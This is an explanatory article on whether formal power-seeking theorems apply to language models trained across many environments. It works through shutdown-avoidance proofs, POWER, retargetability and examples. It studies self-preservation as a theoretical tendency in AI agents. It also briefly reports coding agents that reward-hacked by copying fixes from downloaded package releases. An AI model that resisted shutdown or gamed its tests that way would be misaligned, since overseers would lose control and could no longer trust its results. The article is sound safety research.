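# Whether formal power-seeking theorems apply when training environments have different state spaces

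## The question and the concepts it needs

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, in a given environment, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to stay in operation and keep options open. Before these proofs, Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had each suggested that highly intelligent systems would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps achieve almost any goal. Sceptics replied that this wrongly attributes human drives to machines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addressed the dispute with proofs that trace the tendency to symmetries in the environment rather than to anything human-like in the agent.

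Their set-up holds one environment fixed and lets the goal vary. In the video game Pac-Man, one of their examples, the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement stay the same, but the usual score is replaced with any other score that could be assigned to the game's configurations. Avoiding the ghosts is better under most of these scores, because dying leads to a single "game over" configuration while staying alive leaves thousands of other ways to end up. "Most" here means at least half of the ways to assign the same set of rewards to the configurations, counting each way once. It is not the probability that training produces such a goal.

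Developers now train AI systems in nearly the opposite way. A single language model trains in thousands of environments, such as code repositories, mock office software and search engines, and each task has its own scoring rule. These environments differ in which situations can occur and in how one situation leads to the next. A result about one environment under all possible scoring rules does not obviously apply to an agent trained in thousands of environments, each with one or two scoring rules.

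### Environments, policies and rewards

In the theorems, an environment consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. This is called a Markov decision process, or MDP (strictly, an MDP without rewards). "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there. In Pac-Man, for example, a state is the position of everything on the board, and the actions are the directions of movement.

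A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state. If the states are in a fixed order, the reward function is a vector with one entry per state. A task is an environment with a reward function.

The discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on earns

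R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

or the expected value of this sum where chance plays a part. At γ = 0.5 a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its face value. As γ approaches 1 the distant future swamps everything else, and for the limit itself Turner and colleagues work with the average reward per step. A policy is optimal when no other policy earns more from any state.

The same sum can also be computed from how often the policy visits each state. If a visit at step t has weight γᵗ, the total weights of the visits to each state form a vector with one entry per state, called the visit distribution. The policy's value is the dot product of this vector and the vector of rewards, which has the same length. The environment and the policy determine the visit distribution, and the goal determines the rewards.

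A terminal state is one from which every action leads back to itself. Shutdown is usually modeled as a terminal state. Some reward functions make shutdown the best outcome, because they give it a high reward that the agent collects at every step from then on.

All this assumes an agent that sees the full state and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks hide part of the state and that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to generalise anyway, but did not prove this.

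### How developers train on many environments

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the model repeatedly attempts tasks. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the network's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent's attempt may take hundreds of steps, such as reading files, calling tools and checking results.

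*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) lists four kinds of agent task: 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub, 50,275 search tasks, 5,908 tasks that call for writing and running code in a notebook, and 4,417 general tasks in 1,827 environments that an AI agent synthesised. One of the general tasks asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that repeats no city, hotel or restaurant and keeps within a budget that depends on the price of the hotel. The model can look up hotels, restaurants and transport through functions specific to that environment, and a program checks whether the itinerary meets the requirements. The company first trained a specialist model for each of several domains, used the specialists' output to train a single model, and then trained that model further with reinforcement learning on reasoning, agent and general tasks together.

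Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training across more than 10,000 environments in over 20 domains. An automated pipeline builds the tool-use environments, each with at least 20 tools and matching databases. Here too, the developers trained experts for separate domains and then merged them into one general model.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, describes the most direct mixture, a single training run that combines coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, about 25,000 attempts in all, and the objective averages over the pooled tasks of all four domains. The office tasks alone come from thousands of environments. The security tasks draw on a collection of tens of thousands of confirmed software bugs, and each task requires the model to construct an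 input that triggers one particular bug.

These totals are hard to compare because developers do not agree on what counts as one environment. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on an earlier model in the Xiaomi series, reports about 120,000 coding environments, each presumably one problem in one repository. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between a new task, which changes the objective in a fixed environment, and a new environment, which changes the interaction. The power-seeking theorems vary only the objective. DeepSeek's general tasks average about 2.4 per environment, so this kind of training samples many environments but very few of the reward functions possible in each.

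Training models in many different environments seems likely to continue. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. It reports that the model's later training used a standard algorithm, and it credits essentially all of the gains from that training to larger, more varied and more checkable collections of tasks and environments.

### Why the environments have no common reward function

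Two environments can differ in their states. In a coding task the state is roughly the contents of a repository, while in the trip-planning task it is a database of hotels and trains plus whatever the model has submitted so far. Environments can also differ in their actions, like the five in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), which include a web shop, a household and a grid world.

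Training environments can also have the same states and actions but different transitions. Xiaomi's engineers produced such a pair when they cut their coding environments off from the network. Before that, models had sometimes downloaded a newer release of the package they were supposed to repair and copied the fix from it. Afterwards, the repository and the available commands were the same, but a command that had downloaded the release now failed.

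The environments also differ in their rewards. *MiMo-V2.6* describes scoring code with tests, reproduced web pages mainly by pixel-level similarity, and security tasks by whether the program crashes with the right type of error in the right place. The theorems cover only this kind of variation, and only when the rewards are defined over the same list of states.

The obstacle is that a reward function lists one number per state, so an environment with five states needs a list of five numbers and an environment with six states needs a list of six. Multiplying a six-entry visit distribution by five rewards leaves one state without a reward. The proofs have the same problem because they compare each reward function with its reshufflings, and a reshuffling only reorders the numbers within one list.

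Adding a dummy state to the smaller environment can make the two reward vectors the same length, but it doesn't make their entries correspond in meaning. Suppose the third entry stands for a repository with failing tests in one environment and a confirmed hotel booking in the other. Nothing in either environment determines whether those two states should have the same reward, or whether their rewards should be related at all. Someone has to supply a correspondence between the states, and the same numbers represent different goals under different correspondences.

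A language model's environments can all share one state space if the state is defined as the text the model receives, but this changes the problem. Any input can be treated as one long sequence of tokens, and with a cap on length the number of possible sequences is finite, though enormous. The sequence captures only part of the situation, because a database holds more than the model has looked up, and the same sequence can precede different replies in different environments. Each state also stands for a whole history, so no state recurs before the task is over, and a reward function must assign a number to every possible transcript. It is far from clear that a majority of reward functions means the same thing here as it did in Pac-Man.

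Environments can also be partly alike. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models trained on 50, 75 and 85 tool-use environments gained less from the last ten additions than from the previous twenty-five, and suggests that later environments repeat the logic of earlier ones. This is weak evidence, because ten additions would probably help less than twenty-five anyway. Still, synthetic environments probably overlap somewhat, so a theory for environments that have nothing in common may be stricter than practice requires.

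### Three forms of the question

To ask whether the theorems apply to training of this kind is to ask up to three things.

One question is whether a theorem holds in each environment separately. If an environment meets the theorem's conditions, then most reward functions *for that environment* favour staying in operation. The environments can differ in size because each conclusion covers only one environment's reward functions. But this means that ten thousand environments require ten thousand separate conclusions, and no goal appears in more than one of them.

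Another question is whether a theorem holds for the mixture. Here one agent faces all the environments and its goal must rank the possible outcomes across all of them, so the mixture must first be defined as a single mathematical object. One construction, the joined environment, places the environments side by side in one large environment with no transitions between them. Another, the hidden-label mixture, draws one environment at random and does not tell the agent which. The choice matters because an agent can follow a separate plan for each environment only if it knows which one it is in; otherwise it must hedge. Language-model training probably lies somewhere between the two, since a list of tools often but not always reveals the environment.

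The third is whether a theorem describes the network that training produces. That network uses one set of weights and the same internal features to represent states in all its environments, so what it learns in one environment can change what it does in another. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, for example, reinforcement learning on coding tasks also improved results on other agent tasks and on mathematics. Theorems about optimal policies do not cover such a network, because it need not be optimal in any environment, and we cannot infer from a count of reward functions which goal, if any, it has acquired. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal to learned policies to future work.

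A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Even within a single environment, suppose most reward functions favour state A over state B, and most favour B over C. Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities need not consist of the same reward functions, so it does not follow that most favour both A over B *and* B over C. The problem is greater between environments with different state spaces, because the majorities have no reward functions in common until someone specifies a correspondence.

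### A running example

Two toy environments are enough to distinguish the three forms. In each, the agent begins in a state where it can shut down or continue. Shutting down leads to one final state. Continuing leads to a fork, where the agent picks among several final states. All transitions are deterministic, and the agent stays in whichever final state it reaches.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
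|---|---|---|
| Final state after shutdown | off-1 | off-2 |
| Final states after continuing | a, b | c, d, e |
| Number of final states | 3 | 4 |
| Number of states, with start and fork | 5 | 6 |

All the final states, including a and b, are terminal in the same formal sense as off-1. Nothing in the mathematics marks a state as "off" or penalizes being off. The two actions differ only in the number of final states they can lead to, which is one versus two in environment 1 and one versus three in environment 2.

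If the agent maximises average reward, the rewards for steps along the way don't matter. A goal for environment 1 is then just three numbers, the rewards for off-1, a and b. If these are 0, 1 and 0.5, the optimal agent continues and picks a. With the rewards for off-1 and a swapped, it shuts down at once.

Environment 2 needs four numbers, and the goal just described supplies none of them, not even the reward of off-2. It is natural to treat off-1 and off-2 as the same event and so give them the same reward, but that is an extra assumption that neither environment contains. There is no natural guess about which of c, d and e should match a and b.

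## What the optimal-policy theorems prove about one environment

The missing correspondence does not matter within environment 1. Every goal there is a list of five numbers, so we can ask what share of goals favour continuing over shutting down. Turner, Smith and colleagues first answered such questions in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019), for a narrow class of environments and goals. Turner and colleagues' 2021 NeurIPS version covers far more. Thorstad notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that most later power-seeking theorems build on the 2021 version, but argues that it does not establish power-seeking on a catastrophic scale.

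### Options as visit distributions

The proofs compare visit distributions rather than policies. With the states of environment 1 in a fixed order, an agent at the start has three visit distributions to choose from:

| Plan | start | fork | off-1 | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | γ/(1 − γ) | 0 | 0 |
| Continue, then a | 1 | γ | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) | 0 |
| Continue, then b | 1 | γ | 0 | 0 | γ²/(1 − γ) |

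Each row sums to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, for example, shutting down gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and continuing to a gives (1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). The best value the agent can attain from a state is the largest dot product between the reward vector and a visit distribution available from that state.

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution non-dominated if some reward function makes it strictly better than everything else on the menu. Deleting the dominated distributions never changes the best attainable value, so they don't matter to the theorems. For example, suppose an agent can stay in one state forever, move to a neighbouring state and stay there, or alternate between the two. The visit distribution for alternating is dominated because it is a weighted average of the other two, so its value always lies between theirs. All three rows of the table are non-dominated, because a reward of 1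 on one final state and 0 everywhere else makes the plan that leads there strictly best.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many goals. They write the measure in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. For a distribution of reward functions R,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best value attainable from s under R, and E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The remaining visit weights sum to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the result into a weighted average of future rewards.

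Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in off-1 can only stay there, so its optimal value is r/(1 − γ), where r is the reward of off-1. Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the POWER of off-1 is 1/2 at every discount rate.

From the fork, the agent picks the better of a and b and stays there, so the same steps reduce the fork's POWER to the average of max(r_a, r_b). The chance that both rewards fall below x is x², so this average is ∫₀¹(1 − x²)dx = 2/3. With n permanent options, it is n/(n + 1). The POWER of environment 1's start state depends on the agent's patience. It approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because the agent is then effectively choosing among all three final states. It approaches 2/3 as γ approaches 0, because an impatient agent considers only the reward of the next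 state, which is either off-1 or the fork.

An action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. Continuing therefore seeks POWER compared with shutting down, because it leads to an average POWER of 2/3, while shutting down leads to 1/2.

The fork in environment 2 has three permanent options and a POWER of 3/4, compared with 2/3 in environment 1. These are averages over reward vectors of different lengths, so they are comparable only under the convention that every reward is drawn independently from the same range. The theorems compare states within a single environment, under a single distribution of reward functions.

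POWER is also calculated as if the agent knew how to use every option. Turner and colleagues construct an extreme case with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, one action leads to one outcome, another action leads to a different one, and all the rest lead to a third. The second state has more POWER because it offers three outcomes instead of two, but an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly find only one of the three. In an appendix, they define a variant of POWER for agents of limited ability.

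### Counting the reorderings of a goal

The 2019 version of the theory assumed throughout that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states. Under that assumption, a sufficiently farsighted optimal agent ends up in a given group of terminal states with probability equal to the group's share of all reachable terminal states. For a and b together, that probability is two thirds. In a textbook grid of eleven states, each of which lets the agent stay put, 10/11 of reward functions make it optimal to avoid the state taken to represent shutdown.

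Realistic goals don't assign rewards to states independently. The authors conceded that without assuming independence they could prove little of interest, since a sufficiently tailored distribution could favour any part of an environment. For instance, if a distribution only ever rewards off-1, shutdown is always optimal.

The 2021 version avoids this by counting reward assignments. Five distinct numbers, such as 0, −1, −100, −10,000 and −1,000,000, can be assigned to the five states of environment 1 in 5! = 120 ways, which together form one orbit. An agent that maximises average reward shuts down when off-1 has the highest of the three final rewards. This happens in a third of the assignments, so shutdown is optimal for 40 of them and continuing is optimal for the other 80. Any other five distinct numbers give the same count.

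Repeated reward values make the orbit smaller and produce ties. If one state has reward 1 and the others have 0, the orbit has five members. Shutdown is best when off-1 has the reward, continuing is best when a or b has it, and the agent is indifferent when the start or the fork has it.

In these theorems, an inequality holds for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its strict reverse. Ties count for neither side. Because the condition must hold in each orbit separately, a large majority in one orbit cannot make up for a minority in another.

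The same definition covers distributions over reward functions. Relabelling the states turns the distribution that always rewards off-1 into one that always rewards a and another that always rewards b, and the definition counts all three. A distribution that treats every state alike doesn't change under relabelling, so its orbit has only one member and the comparison reduces to an ordinary inequality of the 2019 kind.

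### What the theorems state

The theorems use a formal sense in which one menu offers everything another does, and possibly more. One menu contains a copy of another if some way of swapping states in pairs turns every item on the smaller menu into an item on the larger one.

Environment 1 does not meet this condition. The visit distribution for shutting down has two non-zero entries and those for continuing have three, so no relabelling turns one into the other. The timing of the visits must match too. If shutdown instead takes an extra step, through a state called power-down, then swapping power-down with the fork, and off-1 with a, turns the plan of shutting down into the plan of continuing to a. Continuing then contains a copy of shutting down and also includes the plan for b.

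By Proposition 6.6, if one state's menu contains a copy of the non-dominated part of another state's menu, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under most bounded reward distributions, at every discount rate. In the modified environment, the fork therefore has at least as much POWER as power-down under most of these distributions.

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, x and y, at the same state, where the menu after x contains a copy of the menu after y. It has two conclusions, each with a condition of its own:

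- If the agent cannot return to the present state after taking y, then x leads to at least as much expected POWER as y under most bounded reward distributions.
- If no third kind of action at the present state leads to any of the states that x or y can reach, then x is optimal at least as often as y under most reward distributions.

In the modified environment, the agent never returns to the start and has no third action, so at every discount rate, continuing is POWER-seeking and tends to be optimal.

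Without the copy condition, the guarantee can fail. In the unmodified environment 1 with γ = 0.5, the agent compares the reward of off-1 with the average of the fork's reward and the better of a and b. With the five numbers above, any very negative reward it cannot avoid dominates that average, so continuing is optimal only when off-1 is worse than both the fork and the better of a and b. That is true in 50 of the 120 assignments, so the majority now favours shutdown. Under independent uniform rewards, continuing would still be optimal about 58% of the time, but the tendency is no longer guaranteed for every orbit. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, gives a more lopsided example. With a skewed reward distribution and a low enough discount rate, it is optimal about 91% of the time to enter a dead end rather than a state that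 keeps a further choice.

Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing by looking only at average reward, which depends on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. For a plan that ends in a terminal state, the share is 1 for that state and 0 for the rest. The theorem applies to two sets of these long-run outcomes, both within the agent's reach, if they meet two conditions. The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller, and the outcomes in the two sets must share no states with any non-dominated outcome outside them that the agent could reach. Then, for most reward functions, it is optimal to end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller.

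Corollary 6.14 is the result relevant to shutdown. If an agent can reach at least two terminal states with certainty, then for most reward functions, ending in any given one is optimal no more often than ending elsewhere. If it can reach three or more, the reverse does not hold. The corollary applies to both environments, since Off-1 is one of three terminal states in environment 1 and one of four in environment 2. When all rewards are distinct, continuing is optimal in environment 1 for 80 permutations of the rewards and shutting down for 40. In environment 2, the counts are 540 and 180.

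Ending in a is also best for only 40 of the 120 assignments, so a is suboptimal for most goals, just as off-1 is. Continuing is best for more assignments because that one action leaves both a and b reachable. The counts also depend on how finely the modeller divides outcomes into states.

### The swap argument

The proof is easiest to see in environment 1 with average reward. If a reward function makes shutdown strictly best, exchanging the rewards of off-1 and a gives a reward function that makes continuing best, because a now has the highest final reward. Different reward functions stay different after the exchange, so each one that favors shutdown is paired with a different one that favors continuing. Shutdown therefore cannot be strictly best for a majority of reward functions.

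More assignments can favor continuing than favor off-1. Exchanging off-1 and a pairs the 40 assignments in which off-1 comes top with the 40 in which a comes top. The 40 in which b comes top have no partner, because the exchange leaves b on top.

For distributions of reward functions, Turner and colleagues run the same argument with probabilities. Write P(x) for the chance that an item on the larger menu is optimal under the original distribution, P(y) for the same chance with the smaller menu, and P′ for the chances after the exchange. If the original distribution favours the smaller menu, then

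P′(x) ≥ P(y) > P(x) ≥ P′(y).

The left-hand inequality holds because the exchange gives the larger menu a copy of whatever made y good. The right-hand inequality follows by applying the same argument in reverse, because exchanging the same pairs again restores the original distribution. This is why the definition of a copy requires exchanges in pairs rather than arbitrary permutations.

The argument could fail if environment 1 had a third action that ended in a or in some sixth state with equal probability. Exchanging the rewards of off-1 and a would also change the value of that action, which might then be higher than the values of both shutting down and continuing. Theorem 6.13 rules this out by requiring that other outcomes share no states with the two sets. Proposition 6.9 rules it out with its condition about other actions.

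### Limits within a single environment

The copy condition requires an exact match, and Turner and colleagues acknowledged that irregular randomness can make it hard to satisfy. Suppose the agent in environment 1 can slip at the fork, so that aiming for a leads to b one time in ten, and aiming for b leads to a one time in ten. Shutting down still puts all of the agent's long-run time in one state, but continuing now splits the probability 0.9 to 0.1 between a and b. Relabelling the states cannot turn a 1 into a 0.9 and a 0.1, so the condition fails.

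The majority can reverse in such a case. With the same five numbers and average reward, the one-in-ten risk of the worse final state outweighs everything else, and shutdown is best in 80 of the 120 assignments. Under independent uniform rewards, however, the slip only lowers the share of goals that favour continuing from about 67% to 63%. A nearly symmetric environment may well keep most of the tendency, but the theorems don't apply to it.

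Another difficulty is that the action with more POWER is not always optimal for most goals. Turner's *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019) describes a student who can go to college and choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College remains open after trade school, so trade school keeps all three careers available and has more POWER. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal for two thirds of goals, because trade school would delay the careers that require college. An appendix to the 2021 version proves that this can happen in a small environment, where one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

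TurnTrout concluded that no theorem could show that agents always head for the most powerful states, because what most goals favour depends on where the agent starts. Proposition 6.9 avoids this problem by requiring that the two actions lead to parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach by other actions and cannot move between in a way that breaks the copy.

Even with a single list of states, two claims can each hold in most reorderings of the rewards but hold together in only a minority. Suppose three actions lead to separate sets of three, two and one final states, and all six states have different rewards. The best of the three states beats the best of the two in 3/5 of the reorderings, and the best of the two beats the single state in 2/3, but both are true in only 1/3.

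Counting every reordering once ignores what designers know. Turner and colleagues noted that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they suspected that avoiding the power-seeking members of an orbit could still be hard. In a much more critical note added in 2023, Turner described the informal account as correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it misrepresents the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning.

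### Where the proofs need one fixed environment

The running example makes it possible to locate each place where a second environment would interrupt the argument.

| Ingredient | What it does in the proofs | What happens with environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reward vector | Makes value a dot product of visits and rewards | Five entries meet six, and the product does not exist |
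| Permutations of the states | Generate the orbit in which reward functions vote | One orbit has up to 120 members and the other up to 720, with none in common |
| Copy relation | Matches a smaller menu to part of a larger one | No permutation turns a vector of five entries into one of six |
| Fixed transitions and starting state | Determine the menu | Each environment has its own menu |
| Full observability | Lets the agent choose a separate action in every state | An agent that cannot tell the two starts apart must take the same action in both |
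| Finiteness | Guarantees a best item on the menu and makes "half an orbit" a number | Still true, with eleven states in all |

The first three rows all result from the environments having different lists of states, one with five states and the other with six. Intuitively, the fork in environment 2 contains a copy of the fork in environment 1 plus one more final state. The definition doesn't cover this relationship, because two states can be swapped only if they are on the same list.

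The theorems also assume full observability, so the set of options includes everything the agent can bring about when it knows exactly which state it is in. An agent with less information has fewer options, and the ones it loses may be those that formed the copy of the smaller option set that the theorems require. The theorems can therefore apply to each of two environments separately and still not apply to an agent that can't tell which one it is in.

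Turner had already removed other assumptions in the 2020 post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, which went through the simplifications of the 2019 paper one by one. Turner extended the results from infinitely farsighted agents to every discount rate, using the idea that one set of paths contains a copy of another. The post also extended the results from deterministic transitions to random ones. The results can also be applied to environments in which the next state depends on several past steps, by converting them into equivalent environments that satisfy the Markov condition.

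The theorems still assumed independent rewards, optimal behaviour, finiteness and full observability. The post originally included proof sketches for rewards that are not independent, but Turner withdrew them after realising that the correct theorems would look different. The orbits in the 2021 version eventually replaced them. Each step extended the theorems to more environments or goals, but they still applied to only one environment at a time. No step allowed a reward function defined on one list of states to count as a goal for a different list.

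Later work changed the setting. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses finite decision trees with a utility for each final outcome, instead of infinite paths through a finite set of states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) keeps the permutations but drops the Markov decision process and the requirement that the agent be optimal.

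## What the retargetability theorem adds

The swap argument uses optimality only to guarantee that when off-1 and a exchange rewards, the agent's choice changes accordingly. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that any procedure whose choices follow such exchanges has the same tendency, whether or not it is optimal. They called these procedures retargetable.

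### Choice as a function of a parameter

Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent by a function p(X | θ), the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its decision procedure has the parameter θ. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else on which permutations act.

Their first example reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: death by a nearby ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. This has the same shape as environment 1, with the ghost in place of off-1. Set A contains the ghost and set B contains the two fruits. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0:

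| Utility function | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| u with ghost and cherry exchanged | 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| u with ghost and apple exchanged | 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| u′ | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| u′ with ghost and cherry exchanged | 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| u′ with ghost and apple exchanged | 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

An agent that maximises utility picks the ghost in two rows and a fruit in four. The counts are the same for an agent that *minimises* utility, because the ghost also has the lowest utility in two rows.

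Another procedure uses no utilities. It takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 for any of the other five numbers changes the choice to a fruit, so the procedure picks a fruit for five of the six parameter values. A "stubborn" procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its parameter never changes its choice.

### The three conditions

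Let Θ be the set of parameters under consideration. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each θ in Θ, there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions. The conditions apply to every parameter θᴬ in the orbit of θ, within Θ, that makes A more likely than B:

1. Each permutation reverses the choice, so B is more likely than A under φᵢ·θᴬ.
2. Each permuted parameter φᵢ·θᴬ is still in Θ.
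3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even when they start from different parameters that favour A.

Theorem 3.6 then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. As in the swap argument, φ₁ turns these into k distinct parameters, all in Θ and all favouring B. So do φ₂ to φₙ, and by the third condition the resulting sets don't overlap, so at least nk parameters favour B. Counting ties, B is at least as likely as A for at least n/(n + 1) of the parameters in every orbit.

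The count fails without the third condition. Turner and Tadepalli give a counterexample that also works with the Pac-Man utilities. Suppose a procedure picks the ghost for the utility functions (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), written in the order ghost, cherry, apple, and picks a fruit for the other three orderings of these values. Swapping the ghost's utility with that of either fruit always moves the choice to a fruit, but the six swaps produce only three different utility functions, each twice. The procedure therefore picks a fruit for three functions and the ghost for three, rather than favoring fruit two to one as it would if the six swaps produced six different functions.

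The second condition concerns which goals are possible. If Θ contains only (10, 5, 0) and (5, 10, 0), only one exchange is usable and the vote is tied. If it contains only (10, 5, 0), the ghost always wins.

The 2021 theorems correspond to n = 1. Turner and colleagues had conjectured that an action with 500 times as many options would be better for at least 500 times as many reward functions, and Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of this for average reward. In the running example, it guarantees a majority for continuing of at least two to one in environment 1 and three to one in environment 2, matching the earlier counts. The guarantee rounds down, so three final states against two gives only n = 1, although an optimal agent with distinct rewards would favour the larger set by three to two. Turner and Tadepalli left the fractional version as a conjecture.

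### Agents that are not optimal

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) relaxes the optimality assumption more modestly, to include policies that fall short of the optimum by at most ε. If one action leads to strictly more POWER than another for optimal agents, it also does so for agents within some positive ε of optimal. But ε may be extremely small, and Turner did not consider the result of much practical interest.

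Retargetability covers agents that are far from optimal. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. Under u it picks the ghost about 99.3% of the time, but in the four rows where a fruit is best it does so less than 1% of the time. A satisficer picks at random among all outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always picks a fruit when the ghost is worth 0, and otherwise it is equally likely to pick the ghost or a fruit. It therefore favours the fruits in two rows, favours the ghost in none and is indifferent in four. This satisfies the theorem, but the tendency is much weaker than "most goals lead to survival" suggests.

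These agents all choose based only on the expected utilities of the available options. If two outcomes are exchanged along with their utilities, the choice probabilities are exchanged too. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every such procedure favours B over A by at least n to one, provided that B contains n copies of A and the exchanges leave the full menu of options unchanged. The result no longer requires optimality but still requires symmetry, so it does not cover the version of environment 1 in which the agent can slip at the fork.

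All these procedures first select an outcome and then bring it about. Bringing it about takes competence, even when the selection is random. A Pac-Man agent that presses buttons at random will soon run into a ghost, but one that picks a final state at random and then steers towards it will usually have to survive for a while.

A simple learning agent can meet the conditions too. Turner and Tadepalli consider one that chooses among five actions. For 100 trials it usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes explores, and afterwards it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If it explores on a tenth of trials, their bound gives it at least a 92% chance of learning the best action. Swapping one action's reward with that of any other redirects what the agent learns, so for any given action, it learns to take one of the other four at least four times as often.

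The result in this example also depends on what the permutations rearrange. Suppose one of the five actions is the only way to survive. If the parameters assign rewards to immediate actions, most of them lead the agent to take one of the other four and die, but if they assign rewards to final outcomes, most favour survival. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

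### Montezuma's Revenge with a reward for every screen

The main worked example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents tend to leave the first room.

The first analysis assumes that the game runs for 1,000 steps and that the reward depends only on the final screen. Every possible screen can have its own reward. Suppose L reachable screens can appear only if the agent has left the room, and S other screens are reachable. The S screens can then be exchanged with ⌊L/S⌋ separate batches of the L screens, where the brackets mean rounding down. For an agent that maximises the final screen's reward, leaving is therefore the better choice at least ⌊L/S⌋ times as often as staying.

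Turner and Tadepalli do not calculate this ratio but argue that it is large because scores, inventories and rooms combine in many ways. The ratio may understate the tendency, because an agent that leaves and comes back can end on a screen that counts as staying.

The parameter here is still a list with one number for each screen, so this analysis has the same problem with separate state spaces as the 2021 theorems. It also counts many reward functions that no designer would write, since most would look like random noise to a human.

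### Montezuma's Revenge with rewards for items

The second analysis replaces the long list with four weights, one each for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The reward is the sum of the weights of all items in the final inventory. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing or with one key, while an agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the weight for keys with each of the other three weights gives three permutations, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that an agent that maximises this reward prefers leaving at least three times as often as staying.

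Suppose one type of item is worth 1 and the others are worth −1. The orbit has four members, one for each type that could be worth 1. Staying can be optimal only when keys are worth 1, because the agent has to leave the room to get any other type.

These weights apply to types of item rather than to screens. Another level could have different rooms, and so different states, but if it contained the same four types of item, the same weights would define a goal in both levels. Turner and Tadepalli analyse only one level, though, and the weightings that make up the majority in one level need not be the same as those in another.

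Describing outcomes by features such as items also changes the strength of the tendency. If a goal for environment 1 can distinguish only between "off" and "on", a and b have the same reward. This leaves only two weights to exchange, so the two-to-one majority for continuing becomes a tie. The three-to-one majority in environment 2 becomes a tie for the same reason. Features can also create a majority. If an environment has two final states after shutdown and two after continuing, neither side has a majority, but merging the two shutdown states into one feature gives continuing a two-to-one advantage.

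Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry between outcomes to carry over to features. Suppose the matrix F converts outcomes into features and P exchanges outcomes. The condition is that some exchange of features, P_f, satisfies P_f F = F P, which means that exchanging outcomes and then converting them gives the same result as converting them and then exchanging the features. When this holds, a larger set that contains a copy of a smaller one still contains a copy of it after the conversion.

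The majority result can fail badly if features can be negative. Suppose one action gains a coin and a gem while another loses one of each. Swapping the coin and gem labels never turns a loss into a gain. If both weights are negative, the losing action scores higher under every reordering of them, so it is not generally true that most reorderings favour gaining resources.

### When the agent cannot explore

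The same game shows how a learning algorithm can fail to be retargetable. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached even the first key. If so, DQN never collected an item, and its training signal would have been zero under every weighting. Permuting the weights therefore could not have trained it to leave the room.

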